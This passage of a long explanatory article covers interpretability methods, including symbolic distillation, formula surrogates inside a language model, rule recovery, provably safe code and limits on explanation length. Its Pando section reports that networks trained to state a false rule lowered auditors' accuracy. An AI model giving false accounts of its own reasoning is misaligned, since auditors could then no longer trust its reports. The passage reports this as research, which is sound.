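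SymTorch, released in February 2026, automates these steps for networks written in PyTorch, a widely used software library. It records a chosen component's inputs and outputs, runs PySR to find a separate formula for each output, and can replace the component with the formulas. The rest of the network can then continue training to partly correct for the errors the formulas introduce.

The search grows so quickly with the number of inputs that a developer usually has to reduce them first. Tan and colleagues mixed the three variables of a chaotic system, the Lorenz equations, into ten measurement channels. They trained a network to compress the ten channels back to three coordinates, then distilled the part of the network that operated on those coordinates into three formulas. The formulas had nearly twice the network's squared error on the training trajectory, but did substantially better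 than the network on average over 200 new trajectories. They look nothing like the textbook equations because they use the coordinates the network learned instead of the original variables.

Distillation gives the neatest results when the developer already knows the governing equation. Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten temperature readings and penalised it for violating the heat equation. Distilling the network gave sin(3.144x) × e^(−1.981t), very close to the exact solution, sin(πx) × e^(−1.974t). Developers of credit models have no comparable equation to impose.

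### Explaining one decision

Even when a simple formula can't be found for the whole network, one may be found for its behavior near a single case. LIME, a popular method from 2016, creates slightly altered copies of one case, runs the network on them and fits a weighted sum to the results. SLIME, which Kei Sen Fong and Mehul Motani introduced in 2025, fits a free-form expression instead and adds nearby real cases. SymTorch includes a version of SLIME.

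Tan and colleagues compared SLIME and LIME on eight datasets, using five cases from each. Six were classification datasets, including German credit records and a diabetes dataset. At the chosen case itself, SLIME's probabilities were closer to the network's than LIME's were in 27 of the 30 classification tests. Two were ties, and LIME was closer in one.

Agreement at a single point can be misleading, though. For one German credit applicant, SLIME matched the network's probability almost exactly, but it gave the same decision as the network for only 5% of similar applicants, weighted by closeness. LIME did equally badly on those similar applicants. An applicant who used either explanation to work out what to change would probably get the wrong answer.

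On the two tables with numeric targets, SLIME beat LIME in all ten cases, but LIME did poorly. Its R² was negative in nine cases, meaning it did worse than always predicting the local average, and fell as low as −74. SLIME's R² was also negative in four cases.

The local formulas can also be hard to read. For another German credit applicant, the expression combines ten inputs through nested sums and products. A weighted sum of the same inputs would at least let the applicant consider each one separately.

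### Formulas inside a language model

Tan and colleagues also replaced parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which expands a list of 1,536 numbers to 8,960 and compresses it back to 1,536. No symbolic search can handle that many inputs, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mixtures of numbers that vary most. They reduced the inputs to 32 mixtures and the outputs to eight, and searched for eight formulas per layer.

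They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.8. The researchers replaced the least sensitive layers first and compared the result with simply skipping the same blocks:

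| Blocks replaced | Perplexity with formulas | Perplexity if skipped | Extra speed with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 30.5 | 51.6 | 28.8% |

The formulas captured little of each block. Removing one block raised perplexity by 0.57, while replacing it with formulas raised it by 0.44, so the formulas prevented only about a fifth of the increase. With seven blocks replaced, they prevented just under a third.

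For up to three blocks, compression caused almost all of the rise in perplexity. Perplexity rose about as much when the original block ran on the compressed numbers as it did with the formulas. But on one early layer, the search for formulas failed. Compression alone raised perplexity by about 5, and adding the formulas raised it by almost 2,000.

The speed gains are also less impressive when compared with an ordinary smaller model. In Tan and colleagues' own table, the version with seven replaced blocks is slower than Llama-3.2-1B (5,578 tokens a second against 6,048) and has a worse perplexity (17.2 against 14.2). This weakens their claim that the versions with one to seven replaced blocks offer some of the best available combinations of speed and perplexity for models of this size. However, perplexities of different model families are only roughly comparable, because each family divides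 text into tokens differently.

Replacing these layers with formulas does not make the model readable. The paper does not print the formulas, and printing them would help little, because each of the 32 inputs is a mixture of 1,536 unnamed internal numbers and the outputs feed into later layers that are still neural. An auditor could recompute one block by hand without learning anything about why the model produced a particular sentence.

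In an experiment with more readable results, Tan and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B pairs of three-digit numbers to add and fitted formulas to its answers. The Pareto front contained the correct formula, x₀ + x₁, but PySR's scoring rule selected a longer one with a sine and a very small correction term. The researchers interpret the longer formula as a sign of systematic errors, though it could also result from fitting a few scattered mistakes. The choice of formula affects whether a reader concludes that the model can add or that it does something strange, so whoever chooses the surrogate can choose one that makes the model look better.

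### Networks designed to become formulas

A developer can also build a network whose parts already correspond to mathematical operations, instead of distilling an ordinary one. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues introduced in 2024, each connection carries an adjustable curve in one variable, and each node only adds its inputs. After training, the analyst removes weak connections and replaces each remaining curve with a named function of similar shape. Such a network could represent debt / income by learning a logarithm for each input, subtracting the second from the first and learning an exponential for the result. In *KAN or MLP* (2024), Runpeng Yu and colleagues compared these networks with ordinary ones of equal size and found that the ordinary ones generally did better, except at representing formulas.

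*SMILE* (Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava, 2026) uses five fixed operations per layer: sine, multiplication, identity, logarithm and exponential. The multiplication unit raises each input to a fitted power and multiplies the results. The lender's formula would need one such unit, with powers of 1 for debt, −1 for income and 0 for late payments, plus a direct connection with a weight of 0.1 for late payments. After training, the program removes connections one at a time, as long as accuracy barely falls. It then refits the remaining constants and rounds them where this makes almost no difference, so 0.0998 might become 0.1.

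On 119 physics equations without noise, SMILE came third in the share of equations it recovered exactly, behind PySR and ParFam. At the highest noise level it came first, because its results got only slightly worse while those of its rivals got much worse. It took an average of 44 seconds per problem.

On 57 real-world tables with no known equation, SMILE's formulas were among the shortest, but several other methods were more accurate. Montazerin and colleagues explain that SMILE looks for products of powers and similar structures, which are common in scientific laws but may be absent from other data. Loan records are closer to the real-world tables than to the physics equations.

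### Robots and controllers

Known laws describe machines better than loan applicants but less completely than planets, since engineers know part of the physics. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) predicted the torques in the six joints of an industrial robot. Their network models inertia, potential energy and friction in separate parts, and they fitted formulas to each part.

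| Version | Average R² across joints |
|---|---|
| Original network | 88.8% |
| Formulas for inertia and energy, network for friction | 88.4% |
| Formulas for all three | 81.5% |
| Ordinary black-box network | 88.1% |

Nearly all of the loss came from friction, which changes abruptly at low speeds. The friction formula had only two terms per joint, and adding more complicated ones did not help. The other formulas are simple in form but not short. There are 334 candidate terms for inertia, energy and friction before the fitting procedure drops any. An engineer could check each term, but nobody could quickly understand them all together.

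That model describes how the robot moves but does not choose its actions. A rule that chooses actions is called a policy. High fidelity is less reassuring for a policy than for a loan decision, because a small error changes the machine's next position, which changes the next input. After many steps, the machine may be in a situation that no sample covered.

In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2018), Daniel Hein, Steffen Udluft and Thomas Runkler compared formulas fitted to imitate a good neural policy with formulas selected for their performance in a learned simulation of the task. The formulas selected for performance did better on three control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. In *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Mikel Landajuela and colleagues also judged formulas by their results in simulation.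 For machines with several controls, they started from a neural policy and replaced its outputs with formulas one at a time.

### Recovering a rule that is known to be there

Nobody knows what rule a real network follows, so it is hard to judge an attempt to extract it. In *Pando* (April 2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues solved this by using models trained on known rules. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy learned its own randomly generated decision tree, which used between one and four of the fields.

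The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, help recover the tree. A stronger language model used ten example decisions and the output of one tool to write a guess at the network's rule. Another model applied that rule to new cases. The table shows how often, in percent, the result matched the network's decision, for networks that had not been trained to explain themselves. The last column is an F1 score for naming the right fields.

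| Information given | 1 field | 2 fields | 3 fields | 4 fields | Naming the fields, 4-field trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 34.0 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 37.3 |
| Examples and gradients | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 48.3 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 56.7 |

Gradients and relevance patching both estimate how strongly each field pushes the decision one way or the other, and both helped. Circuit tracing, which maps chains of internal features, did not help, and neither did two other popular kinds of tool. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from the unhelpful tools either mostly reflected which field the network was reading or hardly varied with anything they measured. These scores were almost unrelated to whether the field affected the decision.

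With four fields, even the best tool produced a written rule that was barely better than a guess. The researchers balanced the trees so that the more common answer made up at most about 60% of cases. Part of the difficulty is the small number of examples, since a full tree of depth four has 16 endings and ten examples leave at least six of them unseen. Every method improved with more examples, and an auditor with unlimited access to a network could ask for thousands.

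The experiment also tested a network's own stated reasons. With a network trained to state its true rule, asking it to complete the phrase "yes, because" raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, more than any internal tool did. With a network trained to state a false rule, the same request lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%. An auditor who does not know how a network was trained cannot rely on its answer.

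Zhong and colleagues describe their setting as favourable, with clearly labelled fields and a short rule that really exists. However, the models were small and the tools worked only on the same ten examples, so there may be better ways to use them. The team had an AI coding agent look for improvements for about a day. After 78 experiments, its best method reached 82.7% accuracy on the car-buying task, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching.

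### From networks to verified code

The most ambitious proposal of this kind, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), would replace powerful neural networks with ordinary programs that come with proofs of their safety. Neural networks would still discover the knowledge. People, with help from AI, would write a specification of what the program must and must not do. AI systems would then write a program that contains the knowledge, along with a formal proof that it meets the specification. Computers would run only programs with valid proofs.

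Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and one proof checker takes only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people would therefore not need to trust, or even understand, the AI that wrote the program. A network learns well because its output changes smoothly with its weights, so a training program can improve it in small steps. They argue that this advantage no longer matters once the network has learned, and that a conventional program should then be able to do the same job with no loss of performance.

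This proposal allows a program of millions of lines, since a machine would check the proof and nobody would have to read the code. The conversion must still be faithful, or at least keep what makes the network useful, and the evidence that this is possible is mixed. The dark-matter formula supports the claim that nothing need be lost. But the fully symbolic robot model lost seven points of R², and the language model got worse with every block that formulas replaced. Those experiments used short formulas and simple search methods, so they do not show that longer programs would also fail. Still, nobody has yet converted a whole language model in this way, and some functions have no short expression.

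Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a network might need human-level general intelligence before it could write out its own knowledge as code, and that the safeguard could then come too late. They would prefer to have another AI read the network from outside, using the kind of interpretability tools that worked poorly on four-field trees. They also note that it took people an enormous effort to verify even one small operating system. AI systems have since become much better at finding formal proofs, so converting the network and writing the specification now look like the harder parts.

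Some properties are easy to specify precisely, such as "nobody with valid credentials is locked out" or "a higher income never leads to a refusal". "Do no harm" is not, and a program can perfectly satisfy a badly written specification. Andrew Dickson adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, so it doesn't cover anything about human bodies or physical machines that the model leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list trustworthy sensors and tamper-proof hardware among the unsolved problems.

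They also argue that proof is the only reliable way to ensure safety, because a system with finitely many states either can be proved safe or can fail in some way. That may be true within a formal model, but failing to find a proof does not show that none exists, and the model may omit a real danger.

Under the proposal, the lender would have to replace the network with the verified program. A proof that higher income never hurts an applicant would apply only to that program. If the network still made the decisions and the program only imitated it, the proof would not protect applicants.

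## How long must an expression be when many inputs matter?

Even a perfect search cannot find a short expression if none exists. The simplest limit comes from the number of inputs. If each of k inputs can change the decision for somebody, each must appear in the formula at least once. An operator with two arguments joins two branches of the tree into one, so joining k inputs takes k − 1 operators, and the expression has at least

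k + (k − 1) = 2k − 1 nodes.

Giving each input its own weight adds a constant and a multiplication sign per input, for a total of 4k − 1.

| Inputs used | Example | Minimum nodes | Nodes in a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The triage score CART | 7 | 15 |
| 42 | The loan equation before pruning | 83 | 167 |
| 77 | Every variable in the Boston emergency records | 153 | 307 |
| 784 | An image of 28 by 28 pixels | 1,567 | 3,135 |
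| 1,536 | The input to one language-model block | 3,071 | 6,143 |

A limit of nine nodes therefore allows at most five inputs. Real formulas usually have well over the minimum number of nodes. Brush's formula for CART has 62 nodes, because thresholds, constants and repeated inputs also count.

### Most rules have no short formula

A rule with few inputs can also need a long formula. Suppose the lender records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible kinds of applicant, and a rule accepts or refuses each kind, so there are 2^1024 possible rules.

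Now count the formulas. Ten inputs and the operators AND, OR and NOT make 13 symbols. If every operator comes before its arguments, a formula needs no brackets, so there are at most 13^s formulas with s symbols. Setting 13^s equal to 2^1024 gives

s = 1,024 / log₂ 13 ≈ 277.

Formulas with up to 276 symbols can express at most 17% of the rules, and formulas with up to 270 symbols can express fewer than one in 28 million. The true shares are lower, because many strings of symbols are not valid formulas and many formulas express the same rule. With 20 yes-or-no facts, the same calculation gives a length of about 232,000 symbols.

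*Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* (2014) gives the classical version of this result, known as the Shannon effect. It concerns circuits, which can reuse an intermediate result, whereas a formula has to write it out again each time. As the number of inputs n grows, almost all yes-or-no functions need about 2^n / n gates, which is close to the most that any function needs.

The counting argument proves that the great majority of rules need long expressions, but it cannot show that any particular rule does, and a real lending rule may need far fewer than 277 symbols. A typical one of the 2^1024 possible rules is like a table filled in by tossing coins. Two applicants who differ by a single late payment get unrelated answers, and knowing the decisions for 1,023 kinds of applicant doesn't help predict the last. No program could learn such a rule from past cases without seeing every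 kind of applicant. Rules that a program can learn have regularities that can make a formula shorter. For example, similar applicants usually get the same answer, and another late payment never helps. "Refuse if at least six of the ten conditions hold" takes 21 nodes if the analyst permits addition and comparison.

### How the operators change the length

The best-studied example is parity, a rule that answers yes if an odd number of conditions hold. The operator XOR is true when exactly one of its two arguments is true. With XOR, the parity of n conditions takes n leaves, one per condition. With only AND, OR and NOT, two conditions already take four:

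(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂).

A formula for the parity of four conditions replaces x₁ with the parity of one pair and x₂ with the parity of the other. Each pair's parity appears twice and takes four leaves each time, so the total is 16. Each time the number of conditions doubles, the number of leaves quadruples, so the formula has n² leaves when n is a power of two. *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2023) uses this construction to show that 4n² leaves are enough for any n.

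Without XOR, any formula for the parity of n conditions needs at least n² leaves. Khrapchenko proved this in 1971 with a method that *The quantum adversary method and classical formula size lower bounds* describes. The method takes a set of cases where the output is no and a set where it is yes, then pairs cases from the two sets that differ in exactly one condition. The number of leaves is at least the average number of partners per "no" case times the average number per "yes" case. With ten conditions, changing any one of them reverses the parity, so every case has ten partners. The formula therefore needs at least 100 leaves, or 199 nodes, compared with 19 nodes if it can use XOR.

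The same method applies to rules that lenders and hospitals might use. For example, a scorecard might give one point for each of 77 conditions and flag anyone who meets a majority of them. An expression for this rule needs at least 39² = 1,521 leaves if it uses only AND, OR and NOT, but just 155 nodes if it can use addition and a comparison sign.

An expression's length also depends on its form. One common form is a set of if-then rules that flags a case if all the conditions in any one rule hold. *Separating Circuits* (2021) proves that parity on n inputs needs at least 2^(n−1) such rules, each of which tests every input.

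| Conditions | Leaves with XOR | Leaves with AND, OR and NOT | Conditions to read in a set of if-then rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 524,288 |

A set of if-then rules has two layers, with ANDs inside an OR. More layers allow a shorter parity formula, but for any fixed number of layers, its length still grows faster than any power of the number of inputs. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this. *The Average Sensitivity of Bounded-Depth Formulas* (2015) gives a lower bound on length that matches the best known construction up to constants in the exponent. Limiting the number of layers can therefore make a formula much longer. But these results mainly describe very large problems. The explicit bound in the computer-checked proof is too weak to be useful for three-layer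 formulas with fewer than 14,400 inputs.

Constants can also hide complexity. Number the 1,024 kinds of applicant from 0 to 1,023 and store the decision for each as one binary digit of a single constant c. If the analyst permits powers, rounding down and remainders, the formula

remainder of ⌊c × 2^m⌋ divided by 2

returns the decision for applicant type m. Computing m from the ten inputs takes 37 nodes and the rest takes seven. Every one of the 2^1024 rules therefore has a formula with 44 nodes, but all the information is in a constant with 1,024 binary digits that nobody could interpret.

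A limit on an expression's size means little until the analyst has fixed which operators are allowed and how precise the constants can be. Otherwise, a developer could define an operator called "risk" that runs a neural network on the applicant's file, and the rule "risk(file) > 0.5" would count as only four nodes.

### Rao's general limits

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) looks for limits that do not depend on a particular set of operators. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount.

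The main result, the complexity gap theorem, states that if the shortest program for an explanation is shorter than the shortest program for the model by more than a constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's program would also compute the model. That program would then be shorter than the shortest program for the model, which is a contradiction.

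Rao also studies how length grows with the number of inputs. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, and assume that the score is Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than L times the distance between two applicants. One way to approximate such a score is to cut the space of applicants into small boxes and store one value per box. To keep the error within ε, the number of boxes has to be roughly

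(L / ε)^d,

where d is the number of inputs. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, three inputs take 1,000 boxes and 20 inputs take 10^20. That is already too many to store, and it leaves out a factor that Rao treats as constant although it grows with d. With that factor included, Rao's own construction needs about 10^27 boxes for 20 inputs.

But this calculation shows only that such a table is sufficient. Some functions have a much shorter description. For example, the average of 20 inputs meets the smoothness condition and can be written with 41 nodes.

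Rao argues that a second theorem, a lower bound, confirms that exponential growth is unavoidable. Under this bound, a program of k bits has an error of at least about L / 2^(k/d). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes at least about d × log₂(L / ε) bits, or about 66 bits for 20 inputs. This minimum grows in proportion to d, not exponentially. The theorem as stated also cannot hold for every Lipschitz function, because a constant score of 0.5 is Lipschitz and has a very short exact description.

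A counting argument shows that the required length does grow exponentially with the number of inputs for the hardest functions. Dividing the range of each of d inputs into five gives 5^d boxes. At the centre of each box, the function can rise to 0.1 or fall to −0.1 without breaking the smoothness condition. If two functions differ in even one box, no single approximation can have an error below 0.1 everywhere for both, so each of the 2^(5^d) patterns needs its own approximation. Most of these need about 5^d bits, which is 125 for three inputs and roughly 10^14 for 20. Like the coin-toss rules, these functions are hard because knowing the value in one box doesn't help predict the value in another.

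Rao claims that the length of a local explanation, which covers only cases close to one applicant, grows only with the logarithm of L × r / ε, where r is how far from the applicant the explanation has to hold. The proof works if r is at most ε / L, which is 0.1 in the example. At that distance, "your score is 0.55, and everyone like you scores within 0.1 of that" is an accurate explanation, but it gives no reason for the score. For larger distances, the proof assumes that a program can return the right value for every small region without storing those values, which is not possible in general.

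### What the theorem says about a real network

The complexity gap theorem compares the lengths of shortest programs, not the sizes of neural networks. A network with a million weights may compute something that fits on one line, as the heat-equation network very nearly did. No general method exists for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, so nobody can measure a network to determine whether it has a short equivalent. The theorem therefore cannot rule one out for a given network.

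Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the explanation and the network disagree on at least one input. That input could be an impossible one, such as an applicant aged 300, and the explanation could still match the network for every actual applicant. Rao also gives a minimum for the worst error, equal to the smallest possible difference between two different outputs. For a yes-or-no decision, this again guarantees only one wrong answer. The minimum is zero for a score that can take any value, because two outputs can be arbitrarily close.

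Rao does prove that short expressions must make large errors on nearly all random rules. Rao's argument implies that fewer than one in 250,000 of the possible rules on the lender's ten inputs can be matched in at least three quarters of cases by a formula of up to 45 symbols. Rao states the result for programs almost as long as the full table of decisions, but the proof covers only programs up to about 18% of that length. The broader claim is false because a program can store 60% of the decisions and give the more common answer for the rest. It is then wrong in at most 20% of cases, which is below the 25% that Rao claims is unavoidable.

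Program length also differs from expression size, because a program can use loops. "Count the conditions that hold and check whether the total is odd" is a short program for any number of conditions. A more extreme example is the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. A program can compute the permanent in a few lines by going through every product in turn, but a table of 13 rows has more than six billion products. Efficient shortcuts exist for the determinant, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved in November 2026 that none exists for the permanent. No calculation that uses only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps below a fixed power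 of the table's size. A function can therefore have a short program, and count as simple by Rao's measure, without having a short expression.

### The claim of regulatory impossibility

Rao concludes from these theorems that regulators must give up at least one of three aims: unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. Rao argues that an unrestricted model can be more complex than any explanation a person could follow, so the explanation must contain an error, which becomes significant as the gap in complexity grows.

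The last step does not follow, because Rao's minimum error depends on how far apart the possible outputs are, not on how complex the model is. Complexity is also a poor measure of capability, since a long table of decisions made by coin toss is extremely complex but useless. Rao establishes only that a regulator cannot demand a short explanation that matches every possible model on every possible input. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be contradictory in this way, but the phrases Rao quotes, such as "sufficient transparency", set no limit on error.

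The conclusion also applies only to surrogates. If the lender makes decisions with the formula itself, the explanation error is zero, regardless of how accurately the formula predicts defaults.

Some of Rao's practical advice does not depend on the disputed step. A workable rule on explanations would state the maximum length, the tolerated error and the cases it covers, and it could set different values for a regulator and a rejected applicant. Unless the rule states a tolerated error, no one can test whether a surrogate makes a decision "fully explainable".

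### Fewer inputs, or better ones

The easiest way to keep a formula short is to use only a few inputs, which worked for the pruned loan equation. Rao gives a theoretical reason why many problems may be simpler than they look. Inputs depend on one another, so real data often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are inputs. In Rao's example, 1,000 inputs vary along only ten dimensions, which lowers the exponent in the box calculation from 1,000 to ten. At an error of 0.1, the calculation still gives roughly ten billion boxes, so this reduction alone does not make an explanation readable.

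Another way is to combine inputs before the search begins. If the lender supplies debt / income as a ready-made input called "debt ratio", the rule becomes

debt ratio + 0.1 × late payments,

which has five nodes instead of seven. Little is lost here, because anyone can check a division. The same device can hide much more. Suppose the lender replaces late payments with a credit bureau's score, which the bureau calculates from hundreds of records. The formula stays at five nodes, but an auditor who reads it learns almost nothing about why the bureau rated an applicant poorly. Even "late payments" depends on someone's decision about whether one day late counts. These choices are part of the decision rule, although the size limit does not count them.

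### Formulas over named concepts

Pixels are hard to use in a readable formula because no single pixel means anything. A concept bottleneck model deals with this by first using a neural network, the encoder, to convert an image into named concepts such as "gray" or "has stripes". A second part, the predictor, then works out the answer from those concepts.

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, used PySR to write the predictor as formulas. In their simplest test, the encoder estimates the angle θ of a pendulum from a picture, and the formula gives the pendulum's horizontal position. The correct answer is 8 × sin θ + 10. The choice of operators had a large effect:

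| Permitted operators | Average nodes | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| +, − | 3 | 3.80 |
| +, −, × | 19 | 2.12 |
| Also sine, logarithm, powers and others | 6 | 0.46 |

The formula was shorter and more accurate when sine was available. But when the researchers supplied the exact formula, the average error was still 0.24, compared with 0.14 for a black box that predicted position directly from the picture. Since the formula was correct, the error came from the encoder's estimates of the angle, and someone who read only the formula would not find it.

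De Santis and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify animals and birds. Each model had a separate formula for every species and chose the species whose formula gave the highest score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Network on concepts" is a small neural network that receives the same concepts as the formulas.

| Task | Black box | Network on concepts | Formulas on concepts | Total nodes in formulas |
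|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 animals, 85 concepts | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 15,839 |
| 50 animals, 9 concepts | 97.6 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 1,106 |
| 200 birds, 112 concepts | 81.7 | 70.4 | 63.9 | 65,408 |

The middle columns show the loss from going through the concepts separately from the loss from replacing the network with formulas. For the birds, the first was about 11 points and the second another six or seven. With nine animal concepts, nearly all of the loss came from the concepts, because nine yes-or-no facts do not distinguish all 50 animals. With 85 concepts, both losses were very small.

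The bird model's formulas were long, averaging 327 nodes per species. Even in a smaller version, the formula for the Laysan albatross used more than 20 concepts and included nested products of tail and underpart colours. The animal formulas with nine concepts were easier to read. A gray coat and paws raised the score for "squirrel", while stripes and flippers lowered it. But a reader still could not tell whether the encoder had recognised gray fur or a gray pavement.

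De Santis and colleagues then gave the model two sets of formulas and a second neural network, the selector, which looks at the image and chooses a set. With nine concepts, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 96.5%, although the total length of the formulas did not increase. The concepts carried no new information, so the 22-point improvement had to come from the selector's choice between the two sets. The researchers present this method as a way to compensate for missing concepts, and they acknowledge that the selector is a black box.

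Information can also leak through the concepts themselves. Some models attach extra, unnamed numbers to each concept, and one of these matched the black box on the birds, with 81.8%. De Santis and colleagues reduced leakage in their own models by training the predictor on correct concept labels and rounding each yes-or-no concept to 0 or 1. They also tested for leakage by replacing the encoder's concepts with the true values, which should correct the answer if it depends on the named concepts. On tasks with numeric answers, the formula model's error fell sharply as they corrected more concepts. When they made the inputs half noise, a model that writes a new formula for every case still performed poorly after they corrected every concept.

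Encoder mistakes affect some forms of predictor more than others. A rule that joins concepts with AND fails if the encoder gets one of them wrong. If each concept is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the encoder gets every concept right 60% of the time for a ten-concept rule, but only 0.3% of the time for a 112-concept rule. With all 112 bird concepts available, one method based on such rules had an accuracy of about 0.5%, no better than guessing among 200 species. Weighted sums reached about 70%, because a single mistake only shifts the total.

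A lender could build a similar model by having a neural network read bank statements and output a concept such as "stable employment". The lending formula might then have only five nodes. But if the network wrongly labeled a freelancer's employment unstable, the freelancer would need to challenge that label, and the formula would not show how the network had reached it.

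## Can people read and check these expressions?

Size limits are based on the assumption that shorter formulas are easier to read. Experiments with people only partly support this: very short formulas are easier to read than very long ones, but two formulas of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Being able to follow a model also does not always help people notice its mistakes. Most participants in these experiments were students, researchers or paid online workers. Nobody appears to have published a test in which professional auditors look for faults planted in a short formula.

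### Working out the answer

For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Marco Virgolin and colleagues generated 1,000 random formulas and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Half of the questions tested simulatability, which is whether a person can work out a model's output for a given case. In one, people had to calculate (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) for x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28 and choose from four answers, of which −41 was correct. The other half were about how the output behaves as one input varies over a range, for example whether it stays within bounds or is undefined for some values. An auditor has to answer questions like these to find out whether a formula fails for certain applicants.

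The team emailed the survey to research groups and university departments and posted it on Reddit and Twitter. They received 334 responses with eight answers each, or 2,672 answers in all. Respondents also rated their confidence in every answer. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, to get a readability score. If 80% of people answered correctly with an average confidence of two thirds, the score would be 53%. They then fitted an equation that predicts the score from a formula's structure:

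score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations.

Powers, roots, sines and cosines are non-arithmetic. The last term counts how often one of them acts directly on the result of another. Two formulas with nine nodes and four operations each show the effect:

| Formula | Non-arithmetic operations | Nested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
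| debt / income + 0.1 × late payments − 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 75.3 |
| debt / income − 0.5^(late payments²) | 2 | 1 | 64.0 |

The upper formula is the invented lender's rule with the cut-off subtracted, so the lender refuses anyone whose result is above zero. The lower formula also rises with debt and late payments, but few readers would see at a glance that the first late payment adds 0.50, the second 0.44 and the third only 0.06.

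According to the equation, a formula that uses only arithmetic would score 69.9 with 21 nodes and would drop to 64 only at about 35 nodes. A nine-node limit would therefore reject the 21-node formula and admit the nested powers, although they score as harder to read.

The equation is only a rough guide. It accounts for about half the variation in the scores, with an R² of 0.51 on the data used for fitting and 0.55 on held-out data. Its average error of 26% is more than twice the difference between the two formulas in the table. The researchers merged formulas with the same four counts and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. They also pooled both kinds of question. No formula was more than four levels deep, and none contained an if-then condition, so the equation cannot be used to score the 62-node clinical formula.

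Virgolin's team also ran genetic programming on 13 data sets, using either the score or the node count as a second objective alongside error. On most of the data sets, the most accurate formulas found with the score had lower errors than those found with the node count. They were often longer but had fewer non-arithmetic operations. The researchers judged them at least as readable as the others, but based this on their own opinion rather than another survey.

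### Remembering a formula

An older experiment gives more support to node count. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, Icke and Rosenberg (2012) showed expressions for ten seconds each to 20 people who had or were studying for graduate degrees. Participants then wrote each expression from memory and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult).

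Each expression up to size 7 had a median rating of 0.3 or less, and at least 16 of the 20 people wrote it correctly. At size 9, between 11 and 13 people succeeded. At size 16 and above, no more than two did. Size alone accounted for 79% of the variation in the ratings of the 25 expressions.

Expressions of the same size can still be very different. The table shows two of size 11. The last column gives the values from Virgolin's equation, with the logarithm counted as another non-arithmetic operation.

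| Expression | Difficulty rating | Written correctly | Readability by Virgolin's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | 0.375 | 12 of 20 | 59.8 |
| (t × x) / u − (y − z) / x | 0.625 | 2 of 20 | 74.4 |

The two studies rank this pair in opposite orders, probably because their tasks differed. Four logarithms in a row form a pattern that is easy to remember, but they are harder to calculate by hand than a few fractions. A doctor applying a rule at the bedside may have to remember it, whereas an auditor can look at the formula but needs to calculate with it.

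Icke and Rosenberg fitted their own equation, in which difficulty rises with an expression's size and depth and falls when the expression consists of more or larger separate blocks. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, but an equation with four features can easily overfit 25 expressions.

Node count is thus a fair way to compare a formula of five nodes with one of 20, but a weak way to choose between formulas of similar length, which is the choice analysts face when they pick one from a Pareto front. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, observe that researchers in the field nevertheless usually measure interpretability by size, which they call a vague notion. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* similarly warns that, for classifiers such as decision trees, equating simple with comprehensible can produce models that are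 neither accurate nor comprehensible.

### A clear model and a large mistake

Someone who can work out a model's answer may still not notice when it is absurd. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on both abilities, with 3,800 online participants in the United States.

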